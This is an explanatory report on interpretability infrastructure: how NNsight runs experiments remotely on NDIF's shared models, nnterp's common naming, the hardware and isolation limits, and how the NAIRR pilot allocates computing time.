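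### From recorded operations to running code

In a post on PyTorch's developer forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, the NNsight team describes how it chose Python's `with` blocks after considering a style closer to Penzai, a similar tool from Google DeepMind. NNsight still uses `with` blocks, but what happens inside them has changed since then.

NDIF's *nnsight*, the package page for version 0.6.2, describes the method that had by then replaced recording operations on stand-ins. When Python reaches a `with model.trace(...)` block, NNsight captures the source code inside it and skips to the end of the block. It then runs that code in a separate thread, a second sequence of instructions that takes turns with the model. When the code needs a value the model has not computed yet, the thread waits. Hooks in the model pass the value to the thread once it is ready, and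 the thread continues until it needs another.

In the three-neuron program, the thread would wait at `target.input` until the calculation reached layer 16. The thread would then change the three numbers and wait again for the model's output.

Because the thread handles actual values, researchers can write more of an experiment in ordinary Python. For example, they can now use an `if` statement to check the length of the vector after layer 10 during the run and halve the vector only if it is unusually long. In the paper's design, Python evaluated the `if` before there was a length to compare, and the sample code for a training loop had to use a special loop supplied by NNsight.

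In exchange, the order of the lines now matters. A program that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, because the model has already passed layer 2 when the thread tries to read it. That program follows the loop rule, and the older design could handle it because it sorted the instructions by the component they depended on. NDIF lists the resulting error as `OutOfOrderError`, but elsewhere on the same page it warns of a deadlock, in which the program waits forever.

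When a model generates several words, a researcher can loop over every generation step with `tracer.iter[:]`. In NNsight 0.6.2, however, code placed after that loop in the same block never runs, because the loop keeps waiting for another step. The documentation for later versions recommends a fixed number of steps, such as `tracer.iter[:5]`.

The change also means that NNsight has to serialise the researcher's code for remote requests, packing it into a form that a server can receive and run. The server described in the paper instead received a list of recorded operations. A server that runs people's code has to do more to protect the machines and the users who share them.

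The current version of NNsight is 0.8.4. The examples in its documentation, NDIF's *nnsight*, now load language models with `TransformersModel` instead of `LanguageModel`, but keep the basic pattern of `trace`, `.save()` and `remote=True`. The library works with any PyTorch model and has built-in support for image generators. NDIF also distributes instructions that coding agents such as Claude Code can use to write NNsight programs.

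NNsight now works with vLLM, one of the fast model-serving programs that in 2024 did not let users inspect or change a model's internals. In NDIF's example, vLLM generates five tokens while the researcher's code collects the model's logits at each step. This could help with experiments on long answers, where generating the text soon takes longer than loading the model.

Old programs may need more than a change of class name. In 0.6.2, a GPT-2 layer returned several items with the activations first, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to reach them. In the examples for 0.8.4, the layer returns the activations directly, and `output[0]` means the first prompt in the batch. An old line that sets `output[0][:]` to zero would still run without an error message. With one prompt it would work as before, but with 32 prompts it would change only the first.

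### The same names in every model

Model developers also give equivalent components different names. GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h` and Llama's at `model.model.layers`, so an experiment written for one fails on the other. Dumas (2025) presents *nnterp*, a library built on NNsight that gives these components common names. For example, `model.layers_output[5]` gives the output of the sixth layer in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma, whatever format the original layer returns it in.

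TransformerLens already offered uniform names for the parts of a model, but its developers have to rewrite each model design by hand, and the rewritten model can give slightly different numbers from the original. nnterp keeps the original code from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open-weight models, and changes only the names researchers use to reach each part.

When it loads a model, nnterp also tests that the outputs have the expected shapes, that an intervention alters the result, and that skipping a layer has the effects it should. If the researcher asks for attention probabilities, which give the weight each token places on earlier ones, nnterp checks that they add up to 1. Dumas reports that version 4.54 of Hugging Face's software changed what Llama and Qwen layers return, which silently broke many interpretability experiments, and that nnterp's tests caught the change on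 the first day. Dumas calls the tests sanity checks, which can miss subtler mistakes.

Several common methods are built in. The logit lens converts a middle layer's vector directly into logits, to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Patchscope moves activations from one prompt into another. Activation steering adds a chosen vector at a layer to shift the model's behaviour.

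The number of models nnterp covers is less clear. Dumas gives 16 families of model designs in the abstract and 21 in the main text, and the appendix lists 26 model classes that passed the tests. Researchers could not yet get attention probabilities for four of those classes, including the one for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models.

nnterp's standard names also do not cover everything. In 2025 Dumas listed the values inside an MLP as future work, and the three neurons in the paper's example are such values. A researcher using nnterp would have to use NNsight's own names for that step, which nnterp allows.

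Dumas also described running nnterp on NDIF as still under exploration. At least part of it worked soon afterwards, because nnterp's documentation includes a `remote` option that runs the logit lens on NDIF's server.

### Workbench, for exploring without code

Workbench is a website that lets people look inside a model without programming. NDIF (2025) opened it for public testing in October 2025 and advertised it as a way to explore a model with 405 billion parameters. *NDIF*, a poster abstract for neuroscientists, lists Workbench, NNsight and nnterp as the project's three core tools and describes Workbench as a tool for quick exploration and teaching.

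Workbench relies on the same service as the libraries. Anyone who runs their own version needs an NDIF key and a Hugging Face access token, according to the set-up instructions in *Workbench*, a copy of its source code on GitHub. A researcher might use the website to find a promising prompt, then write the full experiment in NNsight, where it is easier to repeat over thousands of prompts and share with other groups.

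### Which experiments are awkward or impossible to run remotely

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues claim that NNsight can express any experiment a researcher could write with PyTorch hooks. This is plausible for the programming language itself, since NNsight wraps all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations, but running the experiment on somebody else's machine adds practical limits.

Experiments that return a lot of data are awkward to run remotely. At 60 megabytes a second, the network speed in one of the paper's tests, downloading the 8 GB of activations from 32 long prompts to Llama 2 takes more than two minutes, and a study may need thousands of such batches. Researchers can often avoid these downloads by doing the analysis on the server. For example, to find out whether a layer encodes a certain fact, they can train a small classifier there and download only the classifier. But this requires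 knowing in advance what to measure. Researchers who want to collect the activations first and explore them for weeks are better off running the model on local hardware.

Work that needs human judgement between runs is slow for a similar reason. A session can contain many runs, and later runs can use earlier results, but the researcher has to write all the steps beforehand. A researcher who wants to look at each result before deciding what to try next has to send each step as a separate request.

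Researchers can train on a small scale. The paper includes code for a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that researchers train while leaving the model's own parameters fixed. The example adapter attaches to the last MLP of Llama 3.1 70B, where each vector has 8,192 numbers. It compresses each vector to four numbers and expands it back to 8,192, which takes 2 × 8,192 × 4 = 65,536 new parameters. NDIF creates and trains these parameters on its server, and the researcher downloads the result.

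Retraining the whole model would take another 140 GB of memory for the gradients alone, at 16 bits. It would also require a private copy of the model, because NDIF does not let users permanently alter the shared one. Researchers therefore cannot, for instance, use full retraining on NDIF to give a very large model a hidden bad habit and then study how the model represents it. They could attempt a weaker version of this experiment with an adapter.

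Some values, such as attention probabilities, are hard to reach even though the model computes them. Fast attention software such as Flash Attention does not make these probabilities available, so researchers have to switch to a slower method. nnterp then finds them by looking for a particular variable inside Hugging Face's code, and an update that renames the variable can break the experiment. A researcher working on a local machine can avoid this by staying on an old version, but on a shared server the operators choose the software for everyone.

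Finally, a remote experiment can only use what is on the server. NDIF's public service can't run a laboratory's own retrained model unless NDIF agrees to host it, although the server code is public and a well-equipped group could run its own copy. Code that needs a private database or a specialised program mid-run will also have problems, since the server has neither. NNsight gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, because their developers would have to run NNsight on their own systems.

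## How NDIF runs many researchers' experiments on one loaded model

NDIF loads a large model once and lets many researchers run experiments on that copy, an arrangement called co-tenancy. This saves time because loading a large model takes far longer than most experiments. In the speed tests on four H100 GPUs, NNsight took six seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and a third of a second to patch a batch of sentences. At the same loading speed, Llama 3.1 405B would take about five minutes. If each researcher loaded a private copy, the copies would also occupy much more expensive memory, which would sit idle between experiments.

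### The award and what it pays for

NSF announced its $9 million award to Northeastern University in 2024. The award (number 2408455) is a cooperative agreement that runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, an entry in a database of US government spending. By August 2025, NSF had committed $6.2 million, up from $1.6 million at the start. NSF often commits money for long projects in instalments, so the remaining $2.8 million has not necessarily been cut.

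Northeastern agreed to deliver three things:

- a national computing service that hosts the largest open-weight models and lets many scientists share them
- an open-source library for writing experiments, which became NNsight
- a training programme with online modules, course materials and workshops, developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges

NDIF has a small team for a national service. Its website lists David Bau as director, four other lead researchers, three software engineers and an outreach manager. Its 11-member outside advisory board includes an assistant director of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. NCSA, which runs the NSF-funded machines Delta and DeltaAI, supplies NDIF's computing power, so Northeastern did not have to build its own data centre.

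### Who can use NDIF

NDIF is free and doesn't require a proposal. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, researchers install NNsight, register for an API key (a code sent with each request to identify the user) and start sending experiments.

NDIF's *The Fabric* limits free use of the NSF-funded machines to research and educational users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. They create an account through CILogin, which accepts university credentials. *Remote Execution*, a documentation page for lmprobe, an independent tool that trains classifiers on activations, describes access as limited to users based in the US. NDIF's own wording is the better guide, and it would allow a foreign group with a US collaborator to use the machines.

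Researchers also need the developer's permission to use some models, because NNsight has to download a model's configuration from Hugging Face before it can send a request, and developers can restrict who downloads it. Researchers who don't qualify for NDIF can still use NNsight on their own hardware or run their own version of the server, whose code NDIF publishes.

An ESRF applicant waits roughly six to ten months between proposing an experiment and running it. NDIF can skip panel review because most requests are tiny, and reviewing a half-second experiment would take far more effort than running it. But when demand exceeds capacity, a trivial request can delay an important one because no panel has decided which work matters most.

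NDIF asks users to cite the NNsight paper and email the team when they publish, but it has no rule like SOLEIL's that groups without a paper may lose further beam time.

### From request to result

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how a request travels through the system:

1. NNsight packs up the experiment on the researcher's computer and sends it to NDIF's front end, a web server hosted separately from the GPUs.
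2. A router finds the machines that hold the requested model. It uses Ray, an open-source system for running programs across many machines.
3. The request reaches the model's head node, which sends a copy to every shard. A shard is one part of a model that NDIF has divided among several GPUs.
4. The shards run the model and the experiment together.
5. The head node collects the values that the researcher asked to save and puts them in storage on the front end.
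6. The head node notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads the values and puts them into the program's variables.

Large models complicate the fourth step. NDIF runs models such as Llama 3.1 405B with tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every layer rather than a few complete layers. A vector that the researcher wants to change may therefore be split across several GPUs.

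Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on one GPU, but if NDIF divided it between two, each would hold 7,168 of the 14,336 neurons in the vector entering `down_proj`. The three-neuron experiment changes positions 394, 5490 and 8929. The first two would be on one GPU and the third on the other, where it would be position 1761.

For models that run on vLLM, NDIF solves the problem by having the GPUs exchange their pieces of the vector so that each briefly has a complete copy. Each GPU then runs the same intervention code and keeps only its own slice of the result. The researcher can write `8929` however many GPUs are involved. The exchange takes some time, but far less than sending the vector to the researcher and back.

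Since the paper, a January update to NNsight (Fiotto-Kaufman, 2026) has made the library send functions as Python source code instead of compiled code, so a researcher with Python 3.10 can now use a server with Python 3.11, for example. The update also added a command that compares the software versions on the researcher's computer and the server.

The same update lets the server send a function that is part of an experiment to the researcher's computer, which runs it and uploads the answer before the model continues. This lets researchers consult a private database in the middle of a run. It also adds the network delays that remote execution is supposed to avoid, so it suits experiments that need only a few such steps.

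### Queues and models that are not loaded

After sending a request, a researcher sees a status line that changes from queued to running to completed and shows the time spent in each state. Version 0.5.14 introduced this display, according to NDIF's *Releases* (2026). Researchers can have their program wait for the result, or submit the job and collect the result later.

How long a request waits depends more on what other people are running than on how many people are using the model. If 20 researchers each send a patching request that takes a third of a second and the server runs them one after another, they take about seven seconds in total. One researcher who sends 10,000 of these patching runs in a single session could occupy the model for nearly an hour. Synchrotrons avoid this problem by awarding researchers a fixed number of shifts.

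NDIF could also reduce waiting by running several requests together. GPUs process a batch of prompts more efficiently than the same prompts one at a time, and NNsight already lets a researcher put several prompts in one batch with different interventions on each. Each intervention can access only its own prompt's rows in the batch. The same separation could let a server combine requests from different users, if they all fit in memory.

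Researchers can also reduce the load on the shared model. lmprobe stores the activations it receives from NDIF on the researcher's computer, so repeating an analysis with the same prompts doesn't require another remote run.

NDIF keeps a selection of models loaded, with a single shared copy of each, and loads others on request. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also advertises on-demand loading for checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. Checkpoints let researchers study when a mechanism first appears, but a service could not keep hundreds of them permanently in GPU memory.

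There appear to be no published figures for NDIF's uptime or typical waiting times. Its status page lists the hosted models, which helps researchers run an experiment today but not plan a year of work. The ESRF, by contrast, publishes how much of its scheduled beam time it delivers.

### Compared with an ordinary cluster job

The usual alternative for an academic is a high-performance computing cluster, which assigns whole machines or individual GPUs to one project at a time. The researcher waits for the hardware to become free, loads the model, runs the experiment and releases the hardware. This works well for long calculations but is wasteful for experiments that take less than a second.

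On Delta, an hour on an A100 GPU uses one unit of a project's allocation and an hour on an H200 uses three, according to *NCSA Delta GPU* from ACCESS, the NSF programme that allocates time on many academic supercomputers. A machine with eight H200s therefore uses 24 units an hour. If a researcher reserves one for an afternoon to explore a large model, the project is charged even while the model loads and the researcher reads results, which wastes part of its allocation.

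To measure what remote execution saves, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They patched activations for one batch of 32 sentences, the same task they had used to compare NNsight with other libraries. They ran it directly on the machine with four H100 GPUs and then remotely through an NDIF server on the same type of hardware, taking 128 measurements in each setting.

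Loading time on the cluster rose almost in proportion to the model's size, but on NDIF it was negligible because the server had already loaded the model. Patching took longer on NDIF by a roughly constant amount, the time needed to send the request and return the answer. The remote run was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

That result has to come from avoiding the load. Both routes do the same calculation on similar hardware, and the remote one adds communication. The comparison for a researcher who runs *n* experiments is:

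*time on a cluster = loading time + n × running time*

*time on NDIF = n × (running time + communication time)*

NDIF is faster than the cluster as long as the number of requests multiplied by the communication time per request is less than the cluster's loading time. Suppose, for illustration, that communication takes two seconds per request. Llama 3.1 8B took six seconds to load, so the cluster catches up after three requests. If Llama 3.1 405B takes five minutes to load, the cluster needs 150 requests to catch up. NDIF therefore saves very little time on a small model that fits on a GPU the researcher already has, but a good deal on a very large one. Sending several runs in one session extends the advantage because they share the communication time.

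These formulas leave out waiting time. A cluster user may wait hours for a machine, and an NDIF user may find the model busy or not loaded. The benchmark measured neither delay, so its remote execution times are a best case.

### Compared with Petals

Petals, an open-source system, also lets people use models too large for their own computers. Volunteers each host a few of the model's layers on their own GPUs, and a prompt passes from one volunteer's machine to the next. Petals can run without a supercomputing centre as long as enough volunteers stay connected.

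Petals lets researchers change activations, but only on their own machines. To patch layer 20, a researcher receives the layer's output vectors, alters them and sends them back so the model can continue. With NDIF, the intervention runs on the same server as the model, and the vectors never leave it.

The difference grows with the length of the prompts. For 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens, the running vectors at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B take about 260 MB. At 60 MB a second, sending them to the researcher and back takes almost nine seconds. If the researcher wants only the difference between two logits for each prompt, NDIF can return 32 numbers.

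Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested private copies of NDIF and Petals on a server with one RTX A6000, a 48 GB GPU, over a 60 MB/s network. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction. NDIF could have returned just the predicted token, but the researchers made it return the final vectors, as Petals does, to keep the comparison fair. NDIF was much faster at activation patching.

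The result supports NDIF's main design choice, which is to move the researcher's code to the model. It is weaker evidence of how Petals performs in normal use, because the test ran on one GPU and the data did not have to pass along a chain of volunteers. In normal use, Petals users would face delays between volunteers and NDIF users would compete for the model. As in the cluster benchmark, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues did not measure a busy service.

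Petals does have the advantage that the researcher's code never runs on anyone else's computer, so volunteers don't have to trust it. NDIF, by contrast, has to run code from people its staff have never met.

### Keeping experiments apart

Suppose one researcher sets three neurons of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and another asks the same copy to complete "The truth is the" with no intervention. If the neurons stayed at 10, the second researcher would get a wrong answer and have no reason to suspect it, which would do more harm to science than a crash that everyone would notice.

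NDIF's basic protection is to make every intervention temporary. A change applies only during the run of the researcher who made it, and the model's original calculation stays as it was. Users also can't alter the shared parameters, so an experiment that needs to change a parameter works on a copy.

This separation distinguishes NDIF from Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe as one of NDIF's closest predecessors. Both let researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster, but Garçon runs whatever code they attach to the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues considered this unsafe for sharing because one person's code could interfere with another's work. Each Garçon user therefore needs a separate copy of the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, eight researchers with separate copies would need about 6.5 terabytes of GPU memory, roughly eight times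 as much as with co-tenancy.

A company can more easily afford separate copies of the model, and its users are colleagues. NDIF had neither advantage, so in 2024 its server accepted only intervention graphs. A graph could contain a mistake or use too much memory, but it could not include instructions to open a file or contact another computer.

NNsight now sends Python source code, so NDIF is closer to the design the paper criticised, and the server has to restrict what the code can do.

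NDIF lists a "Python Module Whitelist" among the topics in its guide to remote execution. Python programs get many of their abilities, including file and network access, by importing modules, so a list of approved modules can keep most of these abilities out of an experiment. Researchers who need their own helper code can register it with NNsight, which sends it with the request.

A whitelist is a sensible control, but Python was not designed to confine hostile code, and operators of shared services normally add other barriers. They run the code in a separate process or container with few permissions, limit its time and memory, and block its network access. These measures are harder to apply here than on an ordinary website because the researcher's code needs fast access to activations in the GPU's memory, alongside the shared model. A stricter barrier means copying more data across it, which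 slows experiments.

Ray can run several jobs on one cluster but does not enforce isolation between them. Its documentation makes the platform provider, in this case NDIF, responsible for that. Recent versions can require a token from anyone who connects to the cluster, but this does not isolate admitted users from one another.

The evidence that researchers can safely share a model is therefore stronger for the 2024 design than for the current one. There seems to be no public account of how strictly NDIF confines the Python code users submit, and no independent security test. This risk is tolerable for most research on open-weight models, since the prompts and parameters are usually public. A group working with patient records or unpublished security flaws should first ask NDIF about its protections, or run the server on its own machines.

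Researchers can also check for accidental interference themselves by sending the same prompt, with no interventions, at the start and end of a study and comparing the logits. Tiny differences are normal because GPUs round numbers differently when the batch changes, but a large difference would mean that the model or the server had changed.

### Delta, DeltaAI and the current hardware

The original plan was to run NDIF on DeltaAI. In 2024, NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* described the machine, which had not yet opened, as an ideal host for the project. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues later thanked NCSA staff for their help with DeltaAI, which they called NDIF's primary computing infrastructure.

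NDIF's current pages name Delta instead. *The Fabric* specifies Delta's H200 and A40 GPU nodes (computers with several GPUs each). The most likely explanation is that NDIF has moved its main public service from DeltaAI to Delta, though it may still use DeltaAI for other work.

The H200 nodes suit very large models. In 2024, NSF gave NCSA an extra $4.9 million for Delta, partly for nodes that could handle models needing more than a terabyte of GPU memory, according to NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*. NCSA now lists eight H200 nodes, each with eight 141 GB GPUs, for a total of 1,128 GB of GPU memory per node. DeltaAI is larger overall, with 608 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, but each chip's GPU has 96 GB of memory. At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 405B fits on one H200 node but would need at least nine GH200 chips.

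NDIF has only a small part of Delta. A mid-2026 copy of NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one node of eight H200s and six nodes of four A40s each, for a total of 32 GPUs. *The Fabric* confirms the types of GPU but not the numbers, so the counts are less certain. If they are right, NDIF uses one of Delta's eight H200 nodes and six of its hundred A40 nodes.

According to NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*, an A40 has 48 GB of memory, so each of those smaller nodes has 192 GB. The six together have 1,152 GB, slightly more than the H200 node, but none of them alone can hold a model that needs more than 192 GB. They are suitable for Llama 3.1 70B, which takes 140 GB at 16 bits, and smaller models.

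The home page labels the featured models "hot" or "warm". Llama 3.1 8B and 70B are hot, while Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, are warm. In computing, these words usually mean that a hot model is ready to run and a warm one is stored nearby but must first be moved into GPU memory. Each H200 node has 2 terabytes of ordinary memory, enough to hold both warm models.

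Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 would not fit in the node's GPU memory together. They would need 1,481 GB: 810 GB for Llama at 16 bits and 671 GB for R1 at 8 bits, the precision at which DeepSeek released most of the model's parameters. Researchers who want different large models therefore have to take turns, much like the users of the Linac Coherent Light Source's six stations. Each model has many users, but NDIF runs very few large models at a time.

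NDIF has also featured OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older language model GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1 Schnell. The selection covers a good range of sizes but not of release dates. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Keeping older models available is useful because other groups can repeat published experiments on them. Researchers studying how the newest open-weight models work will have to load them on demand, if those models fit.

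### Which trillion-parameter models would fit

The largest open-weight models of 2026 have a trillion parameters or more. Most are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative MLPs in each layer and use only a few of them for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need a different set, so the whole model still has to be loaded.

The table gives the memory for the parameters alone and compares it with the 1,128 GB in one H200 node.

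| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB, fits | 405 GB, fits | 203 GB, fits |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | 1,342 GB, too large | 671 GB, fits | 336 GB, fits |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB, too large | 1,000 GB, barely fits | 500 GB, fits |
| 1.5 trillion parameters | 3,000 GB, too large | 1,500 GB, too large | 750 GB, fits |
| 2 trillion parameters | 4,000 GB, too large | 2,000 GB, too large | 1,000 GB, barely fits |

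At 16 bits per parameter, the node can hold a model of up to about 560 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need two H200 nodes. Delta has enough of them, but NDIF would have to obtain a second one and run the model across both, and communication between nodes is slower than within each.

At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model leaves 128 GB free, which is enough for many experiments that only read activations. In a model with DeepSeek R1's 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, saving every layer's output for 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens takes about 28 GB at 16 bits per number. Gradients would be much harder to fit, and simultaneous users would have to share the 128 GB.

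Models of up to about 2 trillion parameters fit at 4 bits, but those near the limit leave little room for experiments. The actual totals are slightly higher than the table shows, because 4-bit formats also store numbers used to convert the rounded parameters back to approximately their original values.

Whether 4 bits is acceptable depends on how the developer released the model. A 16-bit model rounded to 4 bits only approximates the original. But the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 with most of its roughly one trillion parameters already in a 4-bit format, so the 4-bit version is the original. It would fit on NDIF's node with several hundred gigabytes to spare.

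A new model has to fit on the node, NNsight has to support its code and number format, and NDIF has to decide that it is worth the space. Loading Kimi K2.5 would push Llama 3.1 405B out of GPU memory for as long as anyone was using the new model.

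## How the NAIRR pilot allocates computing time

A group that wants to retrain a large model, or to study one that NDIF does not host, needs its own machines for weeks or months. Researchers in the United States can apply to the NAIRR pilot for an allocation, a stated amount of computing time or service credit for one project. The pilot has no supercomputer of its own, so it matches applicants with government-funded computing centres and with companies that have agreed to contribute.

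### From the 2020 Act to the pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NSF and the White House science office to lead a task force on a shared national resource for AI research. Its members came from universities, industry and government. Their final report, published in January 2023, suggested starting with a pilot (Bates, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*). In October 2023, an executive order from President Biden gave NSF 90 days to launch the pilot, which opened in January 2024.

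The order and the pilot's first phase both concerned "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2024 that the pilot's resources were particularly for research on AI safety, security and trustworthiness. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* recounts that the pilot continued after President Trump revoked the order. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a permanent operations centre for the pilot.

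The priorities have since widened. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists the pilot's six research focus areas as of September 2025. One combines scientific discovery with improving "AI interpretability, security and trust". The others cover automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools and workforce training. A project on model internals still fits, but it now competes with projects on wildfire detection and drug design.

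### Who contributes, and what

NSF runs the pilot with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The agencies mostly contribute time on existing supercomputers, such as Delta in Illinois and Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh. Companies and non-profits contribute cloud computing, software, datasets and credit for using their models.

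For interpretability, the kind of contribution matters more than its dollar value. On a supercomputer or a rented cloud machine, researchers run models with their own code and can read or change any activation. Credit from OpenAI or Anthropic gives researchers only the usual commercial interface, which doesn't allow activation patching.

The set of donated resources also changes over time. Bates describes a University of Michigan project on energy-storage materials that used Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. By September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as paused, so a new applicant could not have requested the same combination.

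### How much computing the pilot has

CSET made the best-known estimate of the pilot's size. It added up the peak speeds, at 16-bit precision, of the processors in the six computing resources that the pilot offered in April 2024. The total was about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion operations a second, roughly what 5,000 H100 GPUs can do.

The Summit supercomputer in Tennessee accounted for 87.5% of the pilot's computing pool. Summit was due to close in October 2024, and the pilot expected each project on it to need at least a fifth of the system. Without Summit, the pool came to only about 600 H100s.

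Most of these machines were already busy with other science. In an update of August 2024, CSET therefore counted the time that the pilot had actually awarded, about 3.3 million GPU or node hours. For each system, it calculated:

*operations allocated = peak speed × time awarded ÷ number of GPUs or nodes*

The awards counted came to about 3.2 yottaFLOPs, or 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, excluding 750,000 hours that the pilot had not assigned to a particular system. Dividing this by the speed of the whole pool gives 850,000 seconds, or just under ten days of the entire pool running at full speed. Those ten days are a better guide to what researchers received than the figure of 5,000 H100s, which describes the machines that took part.

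Both figures are based on every processor running at its peak speed, which almost never happens. CSET also left out memory, a serious omission for anyone studying the internals of large models.

We found no comparable total for 2026. The closest substitute is the following list of GPU counts for government-funded machines, from Michael and Middelkoop's September 2025 slides.

| GPU type | Number | Systems |
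|---|---|---|
| H100 and GH200 | 1,360 | DeltaAI, Vista, Expanse AI, Bridges-2, Anvil AI |
| A100 | 872 | Delta, Jetstream2, Anvil, Lonestar6 |
| A40 | 400 | Delta |
| V100 | 472 | Bridges-2, Expanse |
| RTX 5000 | 360 | Frontera |

These 3,464 GPUs are equivalent to a little under 2,000 H100s, based on their published speeds. That is about three times the 2024 pool excluding Summit, but well under half of the pool including it. This rough conversion leaves out commercial clouds and specialised AI chips, and counts hardware that pilot projects share with other users. The slides also list 456 GPUs for DeltaAI, while NCSA, which runs the machine, lists 608.

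Horizon, a new supercomputer in Texas, could make these numbers obsolete. Bates wrote that it would start operating during 2026 with 100 times the AI computing capability of Frontera, then NSF's largest system. It is not yet clear how much of Horizon will go to NAIRR projects.

### Writing the proposal

Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, though most resources do not require US citizenship. The project must involve AI, and its results must be open, as they must be for free beam time at a synchrotron. The pilot lists each project's leader, title, abstract and resources on its website.

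The proposal is at most three pages long and covers the scientific goal, an estimate of the resources needed, any technical support required and the team's experience. Michael and Middelkoop advise against writing it like a grant application, since reviewers are judging a request for computing resources. The reviewers want to know whether the group is ready to start, whether the method will work and whether the group needs the resources it requests.

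The estimate is a common weak point. Suppose a group wants to find where Llama 3.1 70B keeps information about capital cities. It has 10,000 pairs of prompts and plans to patch ten token positions at each of the model's 80 layers. In a trial on four H100s, a batch of 32 pairs takes two seconds (an invented figure). The calculation is then:

- 10,000 pairs ÷ 32 per batch = 313 batches
- 313 batches × 80 layers × 10 positions = 250,400 patched batches
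- 250,400 × 2 seconds = 139 hours
- 139 hours × 4 GPUs = 556 GPU-hours

This is a small request by the pilot's standards. One sample proposal that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent requests 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on another type of chip, for 200 training runs. It cites an earlier run that took 500 GPU-hours, so a reviewer can follow the calculation. A weaker sample requests 18,000 hours on nodes with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. It mentions similar experiments that took 1,000 or 2,000 GPU-hours but doesn't explain how it used those numbers to calculate the total.

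(Even the good samples are not perfect. Another one rated excellent puts the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o at $1,335 a month, when the quantities and prices it gives come to $1,375.)

Activation patching may need few computing hours compared with training. The harder requirement is having enough GPUs free at once to hold the model.

### Review, matching and the wait

Groups can submit a proposal at any time, and reviews take place about once a month. Each proposal has two or more reviewers, depending on its size and complexity.

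Successful proposals go to a matching committee with a representative from every resource provider. The committee decides which machine or service suits the project. It may grant a different amount than the group requested, or assign a different system if the requested one is full. Synchrotron applicants, by contrast, normally apply for a particular instrument.

Companies sit on the committee, so they can see what applicants plan to do. Applicants who request only government-funded resources can have their proposals hidden from the non-government partners. A team looking for embarrassing flaws in a contributor's model might well want this, but it would have to give up company credits.

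Applicants hear the result within three months. Setting up accounts and access takes another one to three weeks, so a group may wait almost four months before it runs anything. That wait is shorter than the ESRF's six to ten months but far longer than NDIF's. The group then has up to 12 months to use its allocation and must file progress reports and a final report.

### Start-up, classroom and partnership routes

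The full research route is excessive for a group that only wants to measure how fast its code runs. The pilot has added other ways to get computing time.

| Route | Intended use | Application | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Full projects of up to 12 months | Up to three pages | Within three months |
| Start-up | Tests on one resource for up to three months | Online form, optional extra page | Within two weeks |
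| Classroom | University courses and short training | Three pages, with estimates per student | Similar to research |
| Deep Partnership | Close work with a private partner | Similar to research | Varies by partner |

The start-up route is probably the most useful for newcomers to large models. In the Llama example, the group needs the two-second measurement before it can write a convincing full proposal, and it can use a start-up allocation to get that measurement.

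Deep Partnerships began in August 2025 and add regular help from the partner's staff. *Two Years In*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for analysing private data, describes the route from a partner's side. OpenMined received several proposals and won approval for one, an Indiana University project to remove identifying details from medical records. It concluded that listing a resource on a website is not enough, because researchers also need training and continuing support. It complained that in the pilot's first year reviews were slow and rejected applicants had no clear recourse, but found the process much better in the second. OpenMined is not neutral, since it contributes to the pilot and has its own tools to promote, but its criticisms are specific enough to take seriously.

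### Why an allocation is not a hosted model

An allocation on a supercomputer gives a research group an account and a limited number of computing hours. To study a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the group still has to download the model, install compatible software, split it across several GPUs and wait for all of them to be free. NDIF's staff do the set-up once for all users.

In return, the group can do things that are awkward or impossible with NDIF's shared copy, such as retraining the model or storing activations to explore later.

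The two services also work well together. A group could develop an NNsight experiment on NDIF, count the runs it needs, and then apply to the pilot for machines to run the experiment at full scale with much the same code.

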